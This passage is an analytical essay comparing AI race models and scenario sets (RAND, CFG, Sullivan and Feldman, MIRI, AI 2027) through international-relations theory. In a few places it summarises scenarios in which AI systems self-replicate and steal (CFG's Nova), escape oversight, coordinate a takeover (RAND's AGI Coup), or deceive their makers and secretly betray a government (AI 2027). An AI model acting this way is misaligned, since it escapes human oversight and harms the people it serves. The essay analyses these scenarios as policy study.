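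A more detailed model can still depend on a few guesses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies as AI goes from automating the work of engineers to surpassing the best human scientists. If the companies race, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

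Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. Gan therefore assumed the speed of the race, and used the model to work out how much of it comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each company's neglect of the harm it does to others.

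Even that division depends on the method. If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the extra risk from racing disappears. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of that risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no level of competition produces the racing speed that Gan assumed.

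Gan's model partly supports the requirement in *AI 2040* that companies publish their research. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common speed limit. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private. Friedman's objection also remains, because the model does not explain why the leader would agree to publish.

Models of rival states are based on even less evidence. Nobody has measured k for Washington or Beijing, or how many safe wins either would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Most of these games also treat each state as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy results from many smaller contests within a country, such as American presidential elections, which may reward short-term choices that harm the country later.

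Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. In the worked game, suppose Washington believes q is 0.3 while Beijing believes it is 0.1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but it will race too if it knows what Beijing believes. The outcome is the same whatever the true risk is, so better evidence of danger can help only if it convinces both governments.

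## The theories inside published scenario sets

Anyone who builds a formal model has to write down its payoffs and rules. Scenario writers do not, so their beliefs about states may show only in how they word an axis or why they drop a future. Six questions help to find these beliefs:

- Who acts?
- What do they want?
- Can agreements bind them?
- Can their aims change?
- How many powers count?
- Which end of the coordination axis is missing?

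The assumptions in a scenario indicate whether its author is closer to realism, liberal institutionalism or constructivism, though few authors name a theory and many combine several. These assumptions vary considerably across five scenario sets from 2024 to 2026.

### How the five sets divide the future

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) describes eight futures. They differ in whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and in which of four geopolitical outcomes occurs.

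| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, American companies work closely with their government and get more than a year ahead, so Washington decides who has access to the best AI. In Cold War 2, the United States and China try to deny each other research and resources but end up with roughly equal systems. The Corked Bottle begins with an AI accident that leads to a treaty. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent decline and may use force, perhaps against Taiwan.

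The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings:

- **Plateau:** progress stalls, and AI becomes either an ordinary tool or a source of constant cybercrime.
- **Big AI:** a few American companies dominate the market.
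- **Diplomacy:** an accident pushes governments to cooperate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China run secret state projects.
- **Take-off:** AI improves itself until people can no longer oversee it.

CFG built these scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, which have 512 possible combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

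Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. They build eight "worlds" from three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. In World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, so Washington might need a new Manhattan Project. In World Eight, AI levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing, and the technology resembles earlier ones such as 5G.

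Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use no axes. Writing for MIRI six months before its draft treaty, they describe four paths:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies stay in charge and governments seldom intervene, much as in 2025.
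- **Threat of Sabotage:** rivals hold back each other's AI by threatening to wreck it, as in the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a scenario grid with safety on one axis and inclusion on the other. Both axes describe how AI turns out for people, not how governments treat one another.

### Treaties that fail and treaties that hold

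Of RAND's eight futures, only The Corked Bottle contains a treaty between the United States and China. After an AI system damages critical infrastructure, both countries agree to restrict AGI and let monitors into their data centres. Both then evade the restrictions and keep funding AGI work, because the possible advantage is so large and inspections are patchy. The treaty still slows both countries down and keeps AGI away from terrorists and other outsiders. It therefore works much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, constraining everyone except the great powers.

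Pavel and colleagues give their reason in the discussion after the story, writing that "the fundamental geopolitical rivalry is unaltered by the technology". They describe the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A large enough shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in the worked game. In The Corked Bottle, both governments have just seen a disaster and seriously fear another, but they remain in a prisoner's dilemma.

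The treaty's failure also fits badly with its place in the grid. Pavel and colleagues describe the halted futures as ones where the risk seems so great that no actor develops AGI to maturity. But in one of the two futures in that column, both powers evade the treaty, and the other is a slide towards war. None of the futures includes a halt that governments choose and keep to.

Before settling on the eight futures, Pavel and colleagues showed a more hopeful list to the AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers they interviewed. Two of its outcomes were labeled "Governance Wins". In New Renaissance, people kept AGI under control and used it for a new age of discovery. In The Corked Bottle, development halted because the risks seemed too great. After 26 interviews and further reading, Pavel and colleagues dropped New Renaissance and changed The Corked Bottle into a treaty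 that both powers evade.

The interviews help explain the change but do not fully justify it. Many of the experts doubted that international governance was feasible, mainly because national interests conflict and the technology moves quickly. Others wanted a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral laboratory like the European one for particle physics. Yet the final set includes only futures in which the sceptics are right about cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

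Sullivan and Feldman treat a treaty between the United States and China as a possible policy, but none of the eight worlds in their grid describes what would follow if one succeeded. In World One, they suggest that the two countries might agree to limit development while safety work catches up, but they expect such a deal to be "fragile and hard to sustain" because of distrust, weak verification and the rewards for cheating. They are slightly more hopeful about a deal in World Three, where superintelligence is easy to copy, because both countries would fear its spread to terrorists and rogue states. Such an agreement resembles the joint leadership that Snidal thought a small group of large states could provide.

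CFG includes both kinds of treaty. In its Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. The incident alarms the American and Chinese leaders, but neither will risk falling behind by stopping research at home. They agree only to restrict the public release of more powerful models, partly because each can check whether the other has complied. This follows Keohane's reasoning closely, since the two rivals still distrust each other and limit only what they can observe.

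The two endings of Diplomacy diverge over technical progress. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect when an AI system is being deceptive and to control it reliably. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty only after these advances. The treaty licenses advanced AI, taxes the licensed companies at 25% and sends inspectors to their sites. In Unstable Pause, safety research lags and verification remains doubtful, and within about two years both powers resume using their most advanced systems in what they call controlled pilots.

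CFG's treaty therefore arrives after the greatest danger has passed. It has to divide the benefits and prevent theft, but not stop anyone from building superintelligence while control is still uncertain. In its compute estimates, CFG likewise attributes the main slowdown in Diplomacy to the accident, not to the agreements. It assumes that the compute used for the largest training runs initially grows 3.25-fold a year in both Diplomacy and Arms Race.

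Barnett and Scher ask much more of an agreement. Their Halt would have to last until researchers could proceed safely, possibly for decades, and they expect countries to enforce it together. They rate the risk of war as low under the Halt and high under both the US National Project and Threat of Sabotage. These ratings follow mainly from the general description of each scenario, and they describe a Halt that works. A halt that Beijing suspected Washington of breaking could be as dangerous as a race. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but they don't raise the war rating to account for it.

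Barnett and Scher also see overlap between threats and treaties. They think the standoff in Threat of Sabotage might come to resemble an Off Switch, because countries would have to watch each other's projects so closely.

### What the rivals want

The RAND grid has no column for a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain. Pavel and colleagues considered one but merged it into the columns where one side gains, because shared gains "often" favour one side. This is a claim about relative gains, and it affects how they classify Cold War 2, a scenario in which both powers develop AGI and use it throughout their economies. They place it under gains for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its clear lead. An institutionalist who cared about absolute gains could call the same parity a good result, provided that the two countries avoided war.

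The set is not purely realist. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, the United States and the EU share rules and markets while keeping chips and AGI from China and Russia. Only allies can sustain cooperation in this future. Pavel and colleagues also suggest that unofficial talks between experts could build some trust in Cold War 2, though they expect only limited cooperation.

Both theories about an American lead also appear in the grid. The New '90s takes its name from the period after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, and its premise is close to hegemonic stability theory. Mushroom Cloud Computing fits the preventive war that Levy describes. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, though they note that China has nuclear weapons and much closer ties to the world economy. The New '90s avoids this war by assuming that America's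 adversaries are already too weak to challenge it, but it does not explain how the United States got through the months before they became that weak.

Sullivan and Feldman define success as using AI to support security, prosperity and democratic values, and to extend American advantages over China. They also want AI to help with public health and climate change, so they do not treat every Chinese gain as an American loss. But their China axis gives only one main reason why China might not race, which is that it has decided to spread existing technology and copy American breakthroughs later. They do not consider that Beijing might hold back because it fears losing control of superintelligence or has an understanding with Washington.

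These motives call for different American policies. If China is waiting to copy, the United States can tighten security and use its lead, as Sullivan and Feldman recommend for World Two. If China is holding back because it expects America to do the same, an American push to superintelligence would remove China's reason for restraint. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch for shifts in Chinese investment, but low spending on frontier AI would look much the same under either motive.

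CFG makes a different assumption about governments' motives. It holds that they would not make AI a national security priority unless AI had learned to speed up AI research, so it discarded any arms race without that capability as unrealistic. This rule applies to 128 of the 512 combinations and assumes that governments will judge the technology correctly. Leaders misjudged their weapons in 1914, and Washington and Beijing could likewise race for a breakthrough that never comes. AI disappoints in CFG's Plateau scenario, but the idea of an arms race fades once officials see that the technology will not be decisive.

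CFG treated rivalry and agreement as separate parameters, so a combination could include both large American and Chinese projects to outpace each other and a binding safety treaty. This fits Keohane's definition of cooperation, which starts from conflicting interests, better than a single scale from rivalry to treaty would.

### Whether aims can change, and whose

Governments change their behaviour in all these sets, but they seldom change what they want. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence first, but this is a new strategy within the same rivalry. In The Corked Bottle, the rivalry continues unchanged even after a catastrophe.

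CFG gives public opinion and domestic disagreement more influence. After the Nova incident, the American president's advisers split over whether the greatest threat is now AI or still China. Barnett and Scher depend on a similar change of mind. They admit that political will for a halt was too weak in 2025, and they list how to build a common understanding of AI risk among their most important research questions. In both sets, leaders' beliefs about danger may change so that they fear the technology more than each other.

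Wendt goes further by arguing that two governments can stop regarding each other as threats. None of the published axes or parameters represents this possibility. CFG's initial list of 25 parameters included whether Americans think AI is conscious and whether the world is in recession, but not how the United States and China see each other.

The sets also differ in what they count as an actor. Sullivan and Feldman point out that American companies have their own interests, and that Washington can influence but not direct them. They accept that Chinese institutions may disagree too, but argue that China's behaviour as a whole "will still approximate either racing or not racing". Their grid thus treats China, but not the United States, as a unitary actor. Pavel and colleagues include companies, criminals and, in The AGI Coup, AI systems that coordinate to take power from everyone else.

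Most of the sets focus on two great powers, but in one ending of CFG's Arms Race, the EU becomes a third. China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, the United States agrees to pause some military AI, and outside auditors monitor the truce. The EU then argues that it cannot monitor advanced AI without developing its own.

### The futures that are missing

The table below classifies four of the sets. The classifications are interpretations of the texts, not labels the authors chose. The table omits the OECD grid because none of the six questions can be answered from its axes.

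| | Pavel and colleagues | CFG | Sullivan and Feldman | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts?** | States, companies, non-state groups and, in one future, AI | Governments, companies, the public and AI | The United States, its companies, and China as a single actor | Governments and companies |
| **What do they want?** | Power compared with their rivals | Security and growth, without being dominated | For Washington, prosperity, safety and a lead over China; for Beijing, the frontier or cheap imitation | Safety from AI, or dominance through it |
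| **Can agreements bind?** | They slow the great powers, but both cheat | Yes, if each side can check the other | Perhaps, but not reliably | Yes, if countries enforce them together |
| **Can aims change?** | Hardly at all | Somewhat, after a public accident | China's strategy can, but the rivalry remains | Yes, if leaders come to fear AI itself |
| **How many powers count?** | Usually two, plus allies | Two, or three with the EU | Two | Two |
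| **Which end is missing?** | A treaty that both powers keep | Neither | Both, since no world is defined by war or by a treaty | Open conflict |

Barnett and Scher discuss war at length as a risk, but it is not one of their four scenarios. Their diagram of how one scenario might lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. That assumption suits a search for safe paths, but leaves the set with no branch for what governments should do once fighting has begun.

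The OECD grid lacks the coordination axis. Rivalry can exist in any of its four quadrants, but only as an unstated cause. AI might be unsafe because two countries raced, or because companies were careless in a peaceful world, and the grid would put both futures in the same quadrant. The safe and inclusive quadrant could result from a treaty between equals, a generous dominant power, or countries that each regulated AI well for their own reasons. A government could use the grid to decide which outcome it wanted, but it would need another scenario set to work out whether its rivals would help.

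### Purpose, audience or theory

An omission from a scenario set does not prove that its author holds a particular theory. Pavel and colleagues wanted to describe extreme outcomes for American policymakers and say their set is not comprehensive. They also warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose blind spots may have shaped the scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman were advising Washington on strategy and note that readers could add more axes. Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt, so they may have included a treaty to suit their purpose, just as others may have left one out to suit theirs. CFG wrote for policymakers in Europe, which may be why the EU becomes a great power in one of its endings.

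Other researchers at RAND argue, in a paper described in a RAND newsletter, that at least some cooperation would probably help both the United States and China avoid bad outcomes, though it would take careful diplomacy. The absence of a successful treaty from the eight futures therefore reflects the judgement of one team and its interviewees, rather than a position held by RAND as an institution.

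The purpose of a scenario set explains some of its omissions better than others. Pavel and colleagues wanted futures with a large impact, yet they left out a treaty that kept both powers from building AGI for decades, which would have had a very large one. Sullivan and Feldman's omission of a treaty axis is easier to defend, because planners usually reserve axes for things they cannot control and a treaty is partly Washington's own choice. But Washington has no more control over whether Beijing would sign and keep a treaty than over whether Beijing races, which Sullivan and Feldman did make an axis.

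A scenario set for an American audience can still leave room for a treaty with China. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They arranged four worlds along two axes, the capabilities of AI and the governance structures that might emerge around it. Those structures could include such a treaty, but need not.

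The reasons authors give for omitting a future are better evidence of their theory than the omission is. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said these were less useful to policymakers, not unlikely, so the omission reflects the scenarios' purpose rather than a theory. But CFG also called some arms races unrealistic, which is a claim about how governments behave. Pavel and colleagues made the same kind of claim when they wrote that shared gains tend to favour one side, as did Sullivan and Feldman when they called restraint fragile.

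CFG's methodology also describes how one such belief changed. The team first assumed that a state-backed race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, and CFG added this as the second ending of Arms Race. Readers of the first draft alone could not have told that the conflict came from a theoretical assumption rather than from the technology.

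Listing the assumptions behind each future does not explain why other futures are missing. Pavel and colleagues and CFG both state their assumptions in some detail, and Sullivan and Feldman designed their grid to expose hidden ones. Sullivan and Feldman also recommend that the government keep a plan ready for each of their eight worlds, but officials who followed that advice would have no plan for a future in which Beijing accepted inspections and kept its word.

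## States as single actors in AI scenario narratives

Sullivan and Feldman treat China, but not the United States, as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one consistent set of aims. Such choices are easier to see in long narrative scenarios than in grids, because the writer has to say who gives each order. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known narrative of this kind. It was published through the AI Futures Project in April 2025, about a year before *AI 2040*.

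### Three accounts of one crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explained these events with three models of government.

In the rational actor model, a government chooses the option that best serves its aims. On this model, Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba in 1962 because a blockade showed that he was serious but left Khrushchev time to back down, while an air strike would have killed Russians and might have started a war.

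In the organisational process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that mostly do what they have practised. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out the missile sites as they did at home, where they had never needed to hide them, and failed to camouflage them. American analysts therefore recognised the sites from photographs. A single actor that had shipped the missiles in secret would probably not have left them in plain view.

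In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and influence. The American military chiefs wanted an air strike. Robert Kennedy and Robert McNamara, whom the president trusted more, came to favour the blockade. President Kennedy had also warned publicly against offensive weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were only weeks away, so doing nothing would have badly damaged him politically at home.

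Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three of Allison's models needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis. Readers of scenarios can still use the models as a set of questions about what the state wanted, what its organisations were ready to do, and who took part in the decision.

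### Bargaining on two levels

In Robert Putnam's two-level game (1988), leaders negotiate with other countries and with domestic groups at the same time. Each leader has a win-set, the range of agreements that enough people at home would accept. Acceptance may require a formal vote or just the cooperation of powerful officials. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

A government can fail to keep a commitment without intending to. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II arms control treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Inspections cannot solve this problem because it does not involve concealment.

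Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China in AI, and their leaders are negotiating a treaty that would set how much of that lead remains. The American president would accept any treaty that kept a lead of at least 3 months, and the Chinese leader would accept any that left a gap of no more than 9, so both would sign at 6. But the treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and the senator who would cast the 67th insists on at least 8 months. In Beijing, the generals and Party officials whose cooperation the leader needs will accept at most 5. No gap satisfies both the senator and the officials, so the treaty fails even though both leaders want it and neither would cheat.

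The table shows how the result changes with events at home.

| Situation | American win-set (months of lead kept) | Chinese win-set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm in both countries | 8 to 12 | 0 to 5 | None |
| An AI accident alarms Americans | 4 to 12 | 0 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| The accident alarms both countries | 4 to 12 | 0 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| China steals an American model | 10 to 12 | 0 to 5 | None |
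| Calm, but the president makes a deal without the Senate | 3 to 12 | 0 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

Alarm about AI creates an overlap between the deals the two countries would accept, but alarm about the other country widens the gap. When only Americans are alarmed about AI, the possible deals are close to China's terms, because the American negotiator can no longer say that the Senate would refuse them. Putnam noted that a small win-set, the range of deals that would be approved at home, can strengthen a negotiator, although if both sides have small win-sets, there may be no deal that both would accept.

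The president could avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The next president can leave such a deal just as easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018.

### Who decides in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a powerful system that seems to be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. People survive in the slowdown ending, where the committee stops to rebuild the system.

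| Decision | Who makes it | Who has little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| China's push for advanced AI (2026) | The General Secretary, after pressure from hawks | Chinese companies |
| Whether to nationalise OpenBrain (February 2027) | The President, who defers to advisers from the technology industry | Congress and the courts |
| Whether to keep using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Company leaders and officials, by 6 votes to 4 in either ending | Congress, despite its subpoenas |
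| Whether to accept a Chinese offer to pause (race ending) | The President, on OpenBrain's advice | The public, which mostly wants talks |
| Whether to seek victory or a deal (slowdown ending) | The President, after consulting advisers and the committee | Congress |
| The final treaty (slowdown ending) | Two AI systems design it and "both sides" agree | The Senate, which is not shown voting |

The American half of *AI 2027* is close to Allison's governmental politics model, but with very few players. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the executive branch could stop it. *AI 2027* explains in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so.

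The story describes OpenBrain in more detail than any other actor, and several events follow from its organisational habits. Its security staff mostly cannot impose measures that would slow research, and Chinese spies then steal one of its models. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government knows nothing about the systems it uses internally.

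Firms also limit what the President can do. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The plan works because the rivals' leaders agree to it in return for a place in the merged project. According to the notes, it would have been a political and legal nightmare if they had resisted.

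AI 2027 depicts fewer competing actors in China than in the United States. China's hawks want action against Taiwan, while its doves want another attempt to steal OpenBrain's technology, so they disagree only about how to compete. Real Chinese AI policy has more factions. Chinese safety researchers eventually frighten the General Secretary, but DeepCent never seems to want anything that the Party does not. At other points the scenario treats the country as a single actor. In August 2027, "China comes to many of the same conclusions" as the White House, with no account of who in China reached which conclusions.

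MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's opinion rather than the institute's, objects more to combining the American AI companies into one than to combining the Chinese ones. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close competitors that differ from one another, so a single OpenBrain with a clear lead leaves out much of the race. The researcher accepts treating Chinese companies as one because Beijing is likely to centralise them, but doubts that a whole country "wakes up" to AI at once. The split among American companies might let a centralised China catch up, which would change the balance of power between the two states, the starting point for most theories of world politics.

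### The refused pause, retold

In the race ending of "AI 2027", DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027. China's General Secretary fears both American power and the AI itself, and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the President nods. On a rational actor reading, the United States refuses the treaty because it expects to win.

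An analyst using the organisational process model would look at what each agency had prepared. Earlier in the story, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while diplomats only consider what a treaty might look like. Suppose the President then asks what the government could do within a month. The Pentagon has a plan and OpenBrain can carry on, but nobody has trained inspectors or agreed with Beijing on what they would check. Meanwhile, Chinese spies keep trying to steal American secrets because no one has told them to stop, and Washington takes this as proof of bad faith. The offer lapses, although the President never decided that racing was better. A team of inspectors set up a year earlier could have changed the outcome, even if a different president might not have.

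A retelling under the governmental politics model would include more people. The heads of the trailing American companies tried to have OpenBrain slowed in July, so they might welcome a pause. The Vice President is about to run for president, and most voters distrust AI. If these people reached the President before OpenBrain did, the President might open talks to weaken an unpopular company and help an ally win an election. China's offer and the military balance would be the same. But the talks would depend on an American coalition that could break up after the election, so they would be poor evidence that Washington had come to trust Beijing.

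In *AI 2027*, two changed votes on the committee in October would have led to the other ending, so the scenario does not show that a country with a lead will refuse to stop. The refusal in November also reverses the worked example, because the public would accept talks but the leader blocks them.

### Domestic objections to AI 2040

The deal to delay superintelligence in *AI 2040* needs far more domestic consent because it has to last for years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the deal begins when a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation and China agrees.

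Friedman objects that the United States is not a "unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and they could go to court to defend their property. Congress controls federal spending and writes the laws, agencies have overlapping powers, and the states influence where companies can build data centres and power plants. A formal treaty also needs the Senate's approval. A president elected on a promise to control AI would still face all of these constraints.

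Friedman also argues that a government may be very capable at one task and poor at another. China can finance infrastructure, direct companies and allocate land and electricity, but it is badly suited to independent audits, honest disclosure of military-linked work, or outside limits on the Party. The United States has stronger courts, more private expertise and more allies, but cannot quickly reorganise an industry. According to Friedman, the plan treats each country as if it had the strengths of both. The plan's use of outside experts to evaluate AI systems would help officials understand the technology, but would not give them the legal power to act on what they learned.

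This objection is separate from Friedman's argument that there may be no terms that both governments prefer to the race. Even if they found such terms, the deal could fail in the way the worked example shows. The objection also applies to China, which has no Senate but whose officials, who are used to secrecy, would have to let foreigners in.

*AI 2040* includes some domestic politics. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that in the scenario Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and that AI dominates the 2028 election. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* argues that the scenario still misses an obvious possibility, which is that politicians competing to look tough on unpopular AI companies might take them over. The commenter also doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it under private control.

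The group's public statements answer Friedman only in part. They present the plan as something to aim for, so the group does not have to show that Congress is likely to cooperate. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects another critic's complaint that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. Flexibility might help a deal survive a change of president, but it would not give the first president the authority to sign one. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the scenario by arguing that a future with no unlikely events would be even less likely. That is a fair reply to an objection about a single surprise, but Friedman objects that the plan needs a long series of people to agree, each of whom has something to lose.

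### When one actor is enough

Treating a state as a single actor has advantages. Allison called it a productive shorthand, though one that hides things as well as revealing them. A scenario that included every agency, company and faction would be unreadable, and its author could explain any outcome by saying that one more faction had decided it. Bendor and Hammond similarly thought the governmental politics model had too many variables to explain much.

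Crises also leave decisions to fewer people. Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade only hours before he announced it on television. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that bureaucratic bargaining matters less than Allison thought, because the president chooses most of the people who take part. AI could leave even less time to decide. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if AI progresses as fast as it does in that scenario, there will be no time for safety laws or a popular campaign, and the outcome will depend on a handful of people inside the companies.

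Alexander's argument supports limiting a scenario to a few actors, but not treating a state as a single actor. If a company's leaders and engineers make the decision, calling it "the American decision" hides the most important actor. Congress can also move quickly when it wants to. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have paused state AI laws, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. But that was an ordinary legislative fight, so it is weak evidence of how senators would behave in an emergency.

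Leaders do not control everything their forces do, even when they make every decision themselves. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, expects automation to make armed forces more complicated and more dependent on human judgement, and criticises *AI 2027* for its speculative extrapolation. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about zero. Later progress has made that forecast hard to defend, but the point about organisations does not depend on it.

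Advanced AI could also become a faction of its own. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI trades favours with politicians to gain influence. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's AI negotiates for the Chinese government but secretly betrays it to serve its own interests. The White House knows this because its AI reports the whole discussion, while China's leaders believe that two states have made a deal.

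A scenario generally needs more actors the longer a decision takes or has to last. A scenario about how to answer an attack within a day can reasonably show only one president and a few advisers. The deal in *AI 2040* would have to last through the American elections of 2032 and 2036 and any change of leadership in Beijing, each of which could give people who never agreed to the deal the power to end it.

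## Two powers or many in AI scenarios

Countries that never joined a deal between Washington and Beijing could also make it fail. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes the chips themselves, but most published scenarios give active roles only to the United States and China. This choice reflects an assumption about polarity, the number of great powers in the system. Theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether two powers are safer than several.

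### The case for two and the case for several

Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with many. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) traces his argument to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons deterred both superpowers and each could restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty grows with the number of powers, because each government has more rivals to assess and must guess which coalitions will hold.

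Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. With several powers, an enemy on one issue may be a partner on another, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Each government also has less attention for any one rival. If each divided its attention equally among the others, an arms race that needed a third of a government's attention could start among up to four powers but not among five, where each rival would get only a quarter.

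Waltz agreed that attention would be divided, but thought this would lead governments to misjudge one another. In AI, this would mean that a government with one rival is more likely to race it, but also more likely to know how much progress that rival has made. Kreps worries about governments that cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, which fits Waltz's argument.

Wayman found that the two sides were partly talking about different kinds of bipolarity. In "power bipolarity", two states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies. In "cluster bipolarity", nearly every state belongs to one of two hostile camps. Using data on wars from 1816 to 1965, Wayman found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated among few states. War was also more common when alliances formed two camps in the twentieth century, but not in the nineteenth. These are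 correlations from a small number of historical systems, and the clearest case of power bipolarity, the Cold War, was also the first period with nuclear weapons. They are weak evidence that a world with two very strong powers and many countries in neither camp would have less war.

### Bargaining and inspection with more players

A treaty between two powers needs two sets of inspections, one in each direction. If five powers all inspected one another, they would need twenty. A shared inspectorate would reduce this to five, but every member would have to trust it with its secrets. Each new member also brings its own domestic politics, so the range of terms that everyone can accept narrows.

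More players can also make a deal easier. Countries on good terms with both sides can offer a meeting place or propose terms that neither rival could accept from the other. Wayman's example is Paris, where the United States and North Vietnam agreed to hold talks in 1968.

A third power also changes the arithmetic of relative gains. Suppose again that an AI agreement would give the United States 10 and China 14, and that the United States would refuse it rather than fall 4 behind. If China could make the same deal with the European Union instead, refusing would leave the United States 14 behind China and 10 behind the EU. Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains therefore weakens as the number of comparable states rises. The states must be comparable because the EU could replace the United States in the deal only if it had something similar to offer.

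### How many AI powers there are

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts the notable models that each country produces. Two sources from Epoch AI, a research group, track computing power. *Geopolitics of AI* covers where AI chips end up, and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe, projects future shares of computing power.

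| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, no one else more than 1 |
| AI computing power since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| AI computing power at the end of 2025, by owner (Epoch AI) | Over 70%, held by five companies | Just over 5% | The remainder, which includes other American companies |
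| AI computing power assumed for 2031 (Europe 2031) | Just under 70% | About 15% | Europe about 5%, the rest about 11% |

The model counts depend on judgement, and Stanford HAI has since raised the American total to 59 and the Chinese total to 35. The counts still support a two-power view, and so does the quality of the models. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

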